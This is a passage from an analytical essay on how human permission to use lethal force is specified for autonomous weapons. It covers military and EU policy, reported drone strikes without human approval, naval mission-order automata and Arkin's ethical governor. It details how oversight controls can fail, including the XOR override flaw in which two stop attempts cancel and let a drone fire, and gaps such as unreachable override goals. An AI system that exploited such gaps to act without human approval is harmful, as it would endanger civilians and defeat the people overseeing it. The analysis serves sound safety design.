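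Suppliers have also tried to set limits. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive measures in February and March 2026. A supplier's contract may thus restrict how a military uses a particular product, but only while both sides keep to it.

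### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's rules of November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Wider British policy refers to *meaningful human control*, which means that people must understand and influence a system enough for its use of force to remain theirs, with the qualification that control comes through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility.

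None of these phrases requires a person to approve each target. A British officer could reasonably require approval for the truck beside the house and let a ship's defences fire without it. Another officer might decide that careful planning was enough in both cases, and it would be hard to show a breach from the wording alone.

In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the British government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Such a network is largely meant to speed up targeting, which leaves less time for oversight. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's plans for autonomous targeting over human control and the danger to civilians. He also objects that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. This is a serious problem for a policy built on appropriate oversight, because nobody can tell whether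 the oversight was adequate without knowing whom the strikes killed.

### What is known about attacks without approval

Armed forces have long used some weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. The ICRC cites warship defences that detect and fire on incoming missiles, generally in controlled settings and against clearly defined military objects. Reports of machines selecting people as targets are rarer and much less certain.

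A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone able to attack without a data link, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that a drone operating autonomously had killed anyone. The evidence is stronger for the case near Bakhmut, where drones killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz draws on reports in *New Scientist* and *Ars Technica*, but the claim that AI identified the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with an obvious interest in people believing the technology works. This evidence makes the deaths and the absence of individual approval plausible, but it is unknown how well the drones could tell a soldier from anyone else there.

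The physical evidence is better for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which the *New York Times* reported in August. Forensic analysis indicated that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

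The drone was flying without human control when it killed them, but it does not seem to have selected them as targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators chose a category of target rather than a victim. Under the American definitions, the weapon would be autonomous if the operators had told it to look for propane tanks in general, but semi-autonomous if they had picked out those particular tanks, much like a guided missile that hits the wrong building. In either case, an operator watching live pictures might have steered it away from the building.

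More such attacks may have happened than anyone has reported. Crews have the most reason to use autonomous drones where jamming cuts the radio link, and without that link they may never learn what the drone saw or hit. Reports also come out slowly. In early 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* said there were no verified reports of weapons choosing targets and attacking without human approval, although the Bakhmut attack had already taken place.

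### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty with two tiers of rules. Governments would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and would restrict the rest. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Laurent Gisel of the ICRC described the prohibited weapons as those with the biggest risk of breaking the laws of war.

A person activates an autonomous weapon, and its surroundings then trigger the strike when something matches a general target profile (ICRC, 2026). The concern about unpredictability arises because the user can't determine in advance who or what that will be. By this definition, a weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected is not autonomous. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore in effect require a person to choose each human target, which is a much stricter rule than any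 in the American directive.

The truck is an object, so the ICRC's proposal would restrict an autonomous attack on it without necessarily requiring a person to approve it. The family in the house would depend on those restrictions, such as a limit on where the drone may search, because a rule based on the weapon's target gives bystanders no right to have a person decide.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that works by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in Geneva on 21 November 2026 they told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

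The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference defended the compromise as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision as a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

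A binding text will still need consensus after two years of drafting, so the countries that blocked a treaty mandate can block it too. The experts' existing draft also has a gap. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that it covers human control before and during deployment, but that once jamming cuts off a drone, only the decisions made before launch still count. He wants duties on the states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, renewed the call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

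### Civilian systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets binding rules on human oversight, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include some used in policing, employment and essential services. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Like the American directive, Article 14 mostly specifies what people must be able to do, so a company can comply without having someone approve each decision.

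The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Users may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match could do the most damage in these areas. The rule still goes further than the military policies above, because it requires approval of each individual case and specifies how many people must give it.

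The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems, including biometric identification, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date for these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original date stands unless the postponement became law before then.

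A civilian drone about to crash also falls largely outside these rules. The Act does not give an operator the right to choose the crash site. It leaves the safety of unmanned aircraft to EU aviation law, and requires only that the Commission take provisions such as Article 14 into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

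## How can permission be given before a mission?

The American directive lets a commander make every decision about an attack before launch, and for some machines there is no later chance. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an underwater vehicle can be out of contact for most of its mission, and even at the surface it may have to stay silent to avoid detection. The US Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* project also lists long distances and long periods on station as reasons operators can't supervise such vehicles closely. The commander therefore has to put the permissions and limits into the orders.

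In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018), the school's Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee present a design for orders that a commander can read and a robot can carry out. They based it on how navies treat ships that are out of touch. The captain receives a mission with limits attached, and whoever gave the orders stays responsible for them. A captain who runs into trouble can ask for guidance or use their own judgement. The researchers don't want a robot's mission to depend on either, so its orders must state in advance what it does when a task goes wrong.

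### Orders as a graph of goals

The robot's software has three layers, modelled on a submarine's crew. The bottom layer moves the fins and reads the sensors, as junior sailors would. The middle layer does the work of the watch officers, carrying out whole tasks such as searching an area. The top layer, like the commanding officer, decides which task comes next.

The top layer contains the orders as a graph of goals. The software starts one goal and waits until the middle layer reports success, failure or an impending violation of a constraint. The orders specify the next goal for each outcome.

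An earlier version had only two outcomes, success and failure, and treated an impending violation as a failure. The vehicle stopped what it was doing either way, but a commander may want it to respond differently to an impending violation than to an ordinary failure. A vehicle that has searched one area and found nothing can reasonably search another, while one about to drift into a shipping lane probably should not.

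The group kept reasoning out of the top layer because of its experience with Phoenix, an underwater robot from the 1990s. Phoenix's software used a set of facts and rules to look for a way to satisfy all the mission's goals, in effect by proving that one existed. Its missions at sea succeeded, but nobody could show that the rules would always produce the intended behaviour, and a hidden contradiction among them could have made the vehicle unpredictable. The researchers rule out machine learning in the top layer for similar reasons. They accept it in the lower layers, where whatever it does still has to end in one of the three outcomes.

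### The Mission Execution Automaton

The formal name for this arrangement is a Mission Execution Automaton, defined as M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q0, F):

- Q is a finite, non-empty set of states. Each goal is a state, and so is each way the mission can end.
- Γi is the set of calls that the top layer can make to start a behaviour in the middle layer, such as "search Area A".
- Γr is the finite set of responses that can come back: success, failure or constraint.
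- b is a blank member of Γi that starts nothing. No response follows it, so the mission halts in its current state.
- δ: (Q \ F) × Γr → Q is the transition function. It takes the current state, if that is not a final one, and the response, and gives the next state.
- γ: Q → Γi gives the call that belongs to each state.
- q0 is the state in which the mission starts.
- F is the set of final states, a subset of Q.

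In a state q, the software makes the call γ(q), waits for a response r, and moves to δ(q, r). It repeats this until it reaches a state in F. The designers add constraints by introducing a set C of all the mission's constraints and a mapping τ, which gives each state the subset of C that applies there. They also change Γi and γ so that every call includes its constraints. The middle layer then has to monitor those constraints throughout the task.

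The automaton is a variant of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. An outside agent replaces the tape. The agent can be a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard. A commander can therefore rehearse the orders by playing the vehicle and typing in an outcome for each goal. If the graph has no loops, a mission with five goals has at most 3⁵ = 243 possible runs, so a patient person could check them all.

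Nobody can test the middle layer this thoroughly, because a search has loops and its course depends on the terrain. So the designers set a time limit. A search that exceeds it counts as a failure, for which the graph already has a next step. Rehearsal can therefore show that every report leads to the step the commander intended, but not that the vehicle will send the right report.

### One constraint violation, step by step

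The group's standard example is a search-and-sample mission with five goals. The vehicle searches Area A, takes an environmental sample there, searches Area B, meets a second vehicle in Area C, and returns to base. If it does not find what it is looking for in Area A, it skips the sample and goes to Area B. Some constraints apply to the whole mission, such as the requirement that the vehicle know its position accurately enough. Others apply only to certain goals. For example, all mission systems must be working during the two searches and the sampling, but they need not all be working during the meeting.

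In one simulated run, the search of Area A ended with a constraint. The published log omits which one, but suppose the sampling equipment broke down. The middle layer detects that a mission system is no longer working, stops the search and returns "constraint". The top layer looks up δ(search Area A, constraint), which is the rendezvous in Area C. The vehicle therefore skips Area B, where an ordinary failure would have sent it. The rendezvous doesn't need the sampling equipment, and it succeeds. Another constraint then interrupts the return to base, and the mission aborts.

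In another run, the search, the rendezvous and the return each ended in turn with a constraint violation. This would happen to a vehicle that lost track of its position at the start, because the constraint on knowing its position applies to every goal. Anyone writing a constraint for the whole mission has to consider where a vehicle should end up after violating it, since the vehicle can't pursue any of the remaining goals.

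### Permission to fire on pirates

Mission orders can include permission as one of their constraints. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) lists "permission prerequisites" alongside no-fly zones and time limits. Armed forces already have short codes for standing permissions, and slides from the Naval Postgraduate School include these codes among the military constraints. Under "weapons tight", for instance, a crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

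Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) write in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that people can authorise the critical steps towards lethal force in real time or in advance. They worked out four naval scenarios, with funding from the arms maker Raytheon, in which a robot finds a sailor who has fallen overboard, follows a drifting lifeboat, defends a merchant ship against pirates, or responds to what looks like an attack from a hospital ship.

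*PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) contains the orders for the pirate scenario, in which a drone finds the merchant ship, follows it, photographs the boats around it and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. The next goal is to confirm these classifications, and its description reads "Requires approval by human commander before proceeding further". If the goal succeeds, the drone prepares to warn the pirates. If it fails, the drone returns to following the merchant ship. The third outcome, which the later work calls an exception, sends the drone to its recovery point.

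Every route to an attack passes through this approval, and the drone contacts the commander again before it issues warnings. But neither of these goals mentions firing. If the pirates attack after the warnings, the drone starts shooting at their boats "in priority order" without asking again. Approving the classifications therefore effectively authorises lethal force in advance, under a stated condition. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) does label that step as required to authorise lethal force. But a commander who saw only the question about classifications might think they were only confirming which boats belonged to pirates, much like the operator who sets off an attack by confirming that a house is empty.

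The orders are also vague about what happens if no one answers the request for approval. Many of the goals in Brutzman's file have a time limit of 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes, but the approval has none. Anyone adding one would have to decide what a time-out means. The 2017 position paper allows it to count as a constraint, while the search example treats it as a failure. In the pirate mission, the drone doesn't fire in either case, but a failure keeps it near the merchant ship and an exception sends it home, which would matter to the ship's crew.

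Missing branches cause a similar problem. Under the default rule in the mission diagrams, if a goal has no failure branch, the mission continues after a failure as it would after a success. That is harmless when a photograph doesn't come out. However, the goal "Confirm Mission Authorities" has no failure branch in the file either, so a drone that failed to confirm its authority would carry on with the mission. The later approval step would still stop it from attacking, but a request for permission should never use this default.

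The vehicle must also be able to tell whether a permission is genuine. Brutzman and colleagues propose digitally signing orders and replies and recording every message in a shared ledger, because one lost message about permission could invalidate everything the vehicle does afterwards.

### What the ontology can check before launch

Before launch, software can check the orders against an *ontology*, a machine-readable set of concepts and rules about how they relate. The group's Mission Execution Ontology has concepts such as mission, goal, constraint and vehicle. A mission must start with exactly one goal, and each outcome of a goal can lead to at most one next goal. A constraint on the mission applies to every goal in it. The vehicle must have a behaviour for each goal and be able to detect when it is about to violate any constraint. Orders to stay clear of ships, for example, are not valid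 for a vehicle that has no sensor to detect ships.

These checks can find mistakes that a tired reader would miss. For example, the pirate file includes a goal at which people watching the attack can interrupt or override it, but no other goal leads there. The drone therefore never reaches that goal, although it does look for new orders at another point. The ontology should catch unreachable goals like this one.

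Some of the rules are hard to put into the ontology's language, OWL, which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. This makes it awkward to check that a vehicle can detect *every* constraint, since there might be others that nobody has listed. The rule that a goal can't follow itself also needs separate software. The later scenarios loop on purpose, because a drone may have to repeat the same steps for hours while it follows a ship. Brutzman and colleagues therefore want each loop to end on a condition such as low fuel or a maximum number of rounds, but in 2020 they still left it to future work to express these conditions precisely.

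More seriously, the ontology relies on people's statements about what the vehicle can do. If an engineer states that a sensor can tell pirates from fishermen, the software can check that the orders are consistent with this statement, but not that it is true. It also cannot check whether the commander chose the right constraints. A commander who forgets to exclude the area around houses can still write valid orders for the armed drone. In the pirate file, the need for approval appears only in a free-text description, which the structural rules do not interpret. Someone could remove the approval goal and connect classification directly to the warnings, and the graph would still be well formed. Detecting this change would require a query that looks for missing approvals, or a dedicated policy language for stating permissions in logic.

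Each constraint must also be clearly either met or broken, as with "stay 1,000 metres from any ship". The legal rule that civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage fails this test unless the commander replaces it with something measurable, such as a minimum distance from houses. Choosing that replacement is a moral judgement, which the ontology cannot assess.

There is still little evidence that this works in practice. The group's vehicles completed real missions in Monterey Bay, but the software on board had no ethical constraints. By 2020 the researchers had run the sailor-overboard orders with a person in the loop and laid out all four scenarios in a simulator. They still wanted full demonstrations of every mission and a process that would qualify robots in stages, from rescues close to the ship up to lethal force against an enemy who uses deception.

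### Directives signed in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, in which a commander would decide before deployment what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene, and would accept responsibility for it. This is a military counterpart to the advance care directive, in which a patient tells doctors which treatments to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide.

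Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with the pace of operations as well as lost contact. A defence against missiles or cyberattacks may act too fast for anyone to follow, while an underwater patrol may be so uneventful that its operator stops paying attention. Careful moral reasoning can't go much faster under pressure, so she wants commanders to do it beforehand, in simulation. They would slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones so they could work through the decisions at a human pace with lawyers, engineers and other experts. Arkin's design for an armed robot also includes software that advises the operator on responsibility before the mission.

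The finished directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it needs, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, what records the machine must keep, and what to do with it if it is damaged. Devitt leaves the specific limits to each country. She argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have such a directive, but she doesn't argue that the weapons are justified.

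The naval orders contain little of the commander's reasoning. Their graph of goals determines what the vehicle does next, but it doesn't record why the commander thought the risk acceptable or what they knew about the sensors. Since a directive records those reasons but can't control the vehicle, the two would combine quite well, with the graph as the part of the directive that the machine runs.

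A patient's signed consent counts for little if the doctor left out an important risk. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the facts likewise can't take full moral responsibility for what the machine does. For example, if a drone mistook lorries for launchers in trials, a commander who signs without having seen this has not really authorised that risk.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Devitt considers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, do not put themselves at risk by signing, and replies that they risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. But a patient's directive has authority mainly because it concerns the patient's own body. The family beside the truck has agreed to nothing, so a commander's signature can establish who is accountable for the attack without making it acceptable to them.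 Doctors and relatives can also interpret a medical directive when events turn out differently, but nobody can do this for a drone that is out of contact.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to both proposals is that nobody can foresee every case, and Devitt herself presents much of the evidence for it. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but plenty of evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover the combinations of disease and treatment that occur. War is no easier to predict. Devitt quotes the Prussian general Moltke on how little of a plan survives the first meeting with the enemy's main force, and cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

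She replies that machines, unlike people, "can be limited". Commanders may be able to plan for a subset of a machine's functions, and the machine won't alter the limits on what it may do. The first point is sensible, though it supports only narrow permissions. The second is useful but also risky, because a machine that can't depart from its orders will also carry out bad ones.

The naval researchers reply that a robot doesn't need a plan for every event if it has a safe response to anything its orders don't cover. In their scenarios, a default exception sends the vehicle to its recovery point, and if that fails, it halts and waits for orders. They add that nobody should deploy the system if its orders can't deal properly with lost contact. This is a good answer when stopping is safe, but the damaged aircraft can't halt, so its planners would need to choose crash points in advance.

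The default also works only if the vehicle detects that something is wrong. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when an opponent has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. The software detects nothing unexpected, so it treats the goal as achieved and moves on to the next one in the graph.

In the hospital-ship scenario, an enemy hides transmitters on a friendly hospital ship in port so that its signals resemble an attack. Robots that react to the signals alone would attack the ship. In the safer version of the orders, the robots first try to identify the source and then ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead. Brutzman and colleagues consider this their hardest test, but they wrote the orders knowing about the trick, so it doesn't show how the system would handle one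 they hadn't anticipated. The safer orders also rely on a person who can answer quickly, which may be possible in port but usually isn't for a submerged vehicle.

Without that person, the commander can only narrow the permission. The armed drone might get permission to attack launchers on open ground in one part of the valley until noon, and only if two different kinds of sensor agree. It would then fail to attack some real launchers, and it could still hit a launcher whose crew had just decided to surrender, because nobody had written a constraint for surrender.

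## How can a weapon's software hold permission to fire?

Once the drone in the pirate mission has permission to fire, it can do so later without checking whether that permission still makes sense. The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on a different design, in which the robot stores permission to fire as a true-or-false variable and its software recalculates the value each time the robot proposes an attack. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how people authorise such a robot's missions and how they can change the variable while the robot is in the field.

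### The ethical governor

The value comes from the *ethical governor*, software that sits between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named it after the governor James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The ethical governor can pass on a proposed attack, block it or replace it with a less harmful one.

The governor checks two kinds of constraint. Forbidding constraints rule out an attack. They come mainly from the laws of war, which protect hospitals and cultural property, but the rules of engagement can add others, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission area. Obligating constraints require an attack and come only from the rules of engagement. In one simulated mission, the robot had to attack any enemy convoy it found.

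Each constraint includes a plain description for people and a logical formula for the software. The formula for cultural property is true if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. If the forbidding constraints are F₁ to Fₘ and the obligating constraints are O₁ to Oₙ, the governor's setting G is:

G = ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

G is true only if every F is false and at least one O is true. If nobody has entered an obligation, the robot can't fire. Arkin and colleagues want someone to have specified in advance which targets the robot must attack, even if attacking them would already be permissible, because this makes it easier to say who is responsible.

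Arkin, Ulam and Wagner set out the full order of checks in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. The robot must first identify its target with enough certainty. The governor then tests the prohibitions, followed by the obligations. If these allow an attack, the software searches for the combination of weapon, firing pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It abandons the attack if the harm would still be too great relative to the target's military importance.

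The software also has a rule for surrender, which the permission for the valley lacked. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot treats it as a non-combatant and alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner. But the sensors have to detect the surrender, and Arkin, Ulam and Wagner concede that the technology of the time could not tell targets apart accurately in most situations.

A simulation based on a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters at a funeral illustrates how the governor works. A drone finds enemy soldiers in a cemetery, inside a zone where it may attack. The part of the software that proposes actions is set to attack every enemy it identifies, so it proposes an attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and it reports which constraint applied. The simulation shows that the logic works when it receives correct facts, but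 the designers decided what the drone could see.

For the truck beside the house, a commander could enter an obligation to attack launchers in the valley and a prohibition on attacking anything within 200 metres of a house. The governor would block the attack and report it, but it would not ask for permission, because its constraints can only forbid or require an attack. An operator who wanted the drone to fire would have to override the prohibition, using a procedure meant for breaking the laws of war. On open ground, the drone would fire at a launcher without contacting anyone. "Permission" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what the governor grants, because anyone who authorised the attack did so before launch.

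### Five steps before launch

That advance authorisation goes through the *responsibility adviser*, a program that controls access to the mission-planning software. It works in five steps:

1. The operator logs in with their name, military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server checks these details.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. They can read its history and rehearse it in a simulator.
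3. The program displays the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language. The operator clicks "next" to declare that they are familiar with each one, and then sees related cases from the news and the laws of war that apply to them.
4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these in the same way.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The program then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

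This is more demanding than a signature at the bottom of a mission order, because the operator has to go through every rule that could make the robot attack. The operator reviews the prohibitions less thoroughly, since they have to remember the unchanged ones from training. An operator can also click through the screens without reading them. Arkin and colleagues want the finished system to display expert ethicists' opinions on similar past missions, but the operator would only have to acknowledge having considered them. The typed name records who accepted the mission and which rules were in force, but whether it can make that person responsible is a separate question.

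### The permission-to-fire table

Once the robot is in the field, people can reverse the governor's setting. The final value of the variable is the governor's setting XOR the operator's override. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, which gives four cases:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False (no override) | False | The robot cannot fire |
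| False (do not fire) | True (override) | True | The robot can fire against the governor's rules |
| True (may fire) | False (no override) | True | The robot can fire, as its orders require |
| True (may fire) | True (override) | False | The operator has stopped the robot from firing |

An override is mathematically the same in both directions, but the procedures are very different. One operator can stop the weapon immediately from the console, without first reading an explanation.

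Letting the weapon fire against its rules takes much longer. The system shows the operator each constraint that the attack would violate, with an explanation and, on request, the relevant law. The operator has to tick each one. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then enter separate codes. If they go ahead, the system sends a report to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect people to think carefully because they know the report will be sent.

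They justify having a release by citing the philosopher Michael Walzer, who discusses overriding the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". But they add that it may be wise to leave the release out, so that the robot can err only by failing to fire. This makes sense for the truck, but less for a ship's gun with a missile approaching, where it could be fatal if one person stopped the gun by mistake.

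The *two-key rule* for releases adapts a precept from the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which requires at least two independent messages, in the right order, before any weapon fires. Each message must come from a separate action, but one operator can send both, for instance by arming the weapon and then firing it. This protects against a slip of the hand or a faulty signal. Arkin and colleagues' rule applies only to overrides but requires two different people, so it also protects against one person's bad judgement.

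### When two attempts to stop the weapon cancel out

The table from Arkin and colleagues implies a hazard in the XOR rule that they do not discuss. Suppose the drone has permission to attack a launcher on open ground. The operator sees a child nearby and overrides, which changes the final value from true to false. A second later the drone's sensors detect a house, and the governor withdraws permission. The override is still on, so the final value is now false XOR true, which is true. The drone can then fire, although the operator and the governor both acted to prevent the attack.

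This coincidence is more likely than it sounds, because one event can cause both actions. Arkin's laboratory also built an *ethical adaptor*, which keeps a running score called "guilt". The score rises if, for example, an attack does more civilian damage than the software predicted. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once the score exceeds a set maximum, the robot can't receive permission to fire again until people have reviewed the mission, unless operators override the restriction. In one simulation, the robot predicted that a bomb would kill no civilians, but it killed two. An operator who saw that might well use the stop control just as the adaptor was calculating the score.

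The two-person rule protects against only some of these cases. If the governor withdraws permission first, the setting is already false when the operator's override arrives. Software that checks the setting at that moment will treat the override as an attempt to release the weapon and require a second person, so the drone can't fire. But if the operator acts first, the override is a proper one-person stop. It becomes a release only when the governor's setting changes, and no one is then pressing anything that would trigger the check for a second person. To catch this, the software would have to repeat the check whenever either input changed. Even then, the setting could change between the check and the calculation.

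Other parts of the design might prevent the shot. Arkin and colleagues write that a command override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, and they recommend a warning and a second pull of the trigger before a person fires against the rules. If the robot can't fire by itself in that state, the wrong value would enable the weapon without firing it. They also say the emergency stop sets the variable directly to false, which would be safe if the governor could not set it back. An engineer could avoid the hazard by working from that description instead of implementing the table literally.

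Separate commands for stopping and releasing would remove the problem. Let S be true once any operator has ordered a stop, and let R be true only while a release order from two authorised people is in force. The final value P would then be:

P = ¬S ∧ (G ∨ R)

This gives the same results as Arkin's table in all four cases, if each override is entered as the command the operator intended. But when S is true, P is false whatever the governor does. If two operators order a stop, the second order changes nothing, whereas a second press on a single override button might cancel the first.

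American safety guidance supports this separation. The 2007 guide reserves the final firing switch for a single function. It also tells designers to consider *race conditions*, errors that depend on which of two signals arrives first. The Department of Defense's newer *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls for an abort function that puts the machine into a safe state. It also suggests making safety-significant commands valid only for a set period. A time limit suits a release, which should cover one target for a short time, but a stop should last until someone deliberately clears it.

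Under the 2021 guide, machines should also reject commands that are not valid in their current state. A stop order has to be valid in every state, because rejecting one could be dangerous. Suppose the governor has already forbidden an attack, so the drone rejects the operator's stop order as unnecessary. If the governor restores permission a second later, the drone can fire. The guide requires the controls to notify the operator of a rejected command, but one second may not be long enough to react.

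### The feasibility test and later work

Arkin and colleagues tested a partly built version of the responsibility adviser. An experimenter posed as a new user and tried to start two missions. One was based on the Taliban funeral. The adviser correctly displayed an obligation to fire on the enemy and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property.

The other mission was based on video from an American Apache helicopter. The crew fired at three insurgents who were planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and were then instructed to kill the wounded man. For a similar drone mission, the adviser displayed the operator's obligations concerning prisoners and the laws of war.

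The test showed that the program could find the relevant rules and display them, but not that a soldier would read them, understand them or act differently. It also did not cover overrides in the field. The helicopter case gives particularly little reason for optimism, because the pilot was acting on an instruction and a reminder before take-off might not have changed the outcome.

Arkin and colleagues wrote that further experiments would compare users with and without the adviser. Arkin's final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes a prototype and a demonstration of the adviser but no user trial. The project page of his Mobile Robot Lab lists no publication on such a trial either.

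The laboratory also tested the governor and the adaptor in simulation. The designers chose the guilt thresholds and weights arbitrarily, as Arkin, Ulam and Wagner acknowledge, and intended only a proof of concept. Arkin told Robohub that his team was using a later version, the "intervening ethical governor", for health care. That suggests the design can be adapted to other work, but it isn't evidence that the original would control a weapon reliably.

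### Objections to the governor

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) argues that the comparison with Watt's governor is dangerously misleading because it overlooks a conflict of interest affecting the robot's designer and operator. The army that writes the robot's constraints also wants the robot to win. The steam engine posed no such conflict, because its owner wanted it to run at a safe speed. According to the paper, this conflict makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

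A governor with the right rules and accurate sensors would still block an attack on a funeral, so "impossible" seems too strong. But the conflict of interest does expose a gap in the two-key rule, which applies only when people want to break a constraint already in the software. A commander who wanted to attack launchers near houses could leave out the 200-metre prohibition. The drone could then attack the launchers without a second person's approval or a report to anyone.

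The paper also objects that the governor confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and that it leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin could reply that his robot does refuse unlawful orders, but the governor refuses an order only if somebody has already entered a rule against it, which is closer to obeying an earlier order than to dissent. In a survey from the same project, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man with a lot of computer experience, so the figure may not reflect wider opinion.

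Better rules would not answer every objection to autonomous weapons. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes them even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, because the human capacity to act is important. Arkin's obligating constraints show why losing that capacity is a concern. A soldier may still spare a lawful target, perhaps because the man is running away and looks about sixteen. Arkin's robot fires if an obligation applies, no prohibition applies and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The man would then be spared only if an operator were watching, had a working radio link and ordered the robot to stop in time.

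## How can permissions and requests be written in logic?

The ethical governor's constraints can forbid an attack or require one, but they can't permit one without requiring it. Commanders often want a drone that may attack launchers but doesn't have to. Anyone who puts such an order into software has to decide whether "may" means that no rule forbids the attack or that somebody has expressly permitted it.

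An action may count as permitted when no rule forbids it, or only when a rule expressly permits it. Both readings give the same result when the orders cover the case. Suppose the orders permit attacks on launchers in the valley and forbid attacks within 200 metres of a house, and a drone finds a fuel lorry in an open field, which nobody anticipated. Under the first reading, the drone can attack the lorry. Under the second, it has to hold fire or ask. A designer who chooses either reading decides every unforeseen case in advance.

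### Two kinds of permission

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, uses O for obligation, P for permission and F for prohibition. If φ stands for "the drone attacks the lorry", then Oφ means that it must attack, Pφ that it may, and Fφ that it must not. A prohibition is a duty not to do something, so Fφ = O¬φ. The standard system defines permission as the absence of a prohibition:

Pφ = ¬O¬φ

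Logicians call this *weak permission*. It leaves no room between permitted and forbidden, so the drone may attack the lorry.

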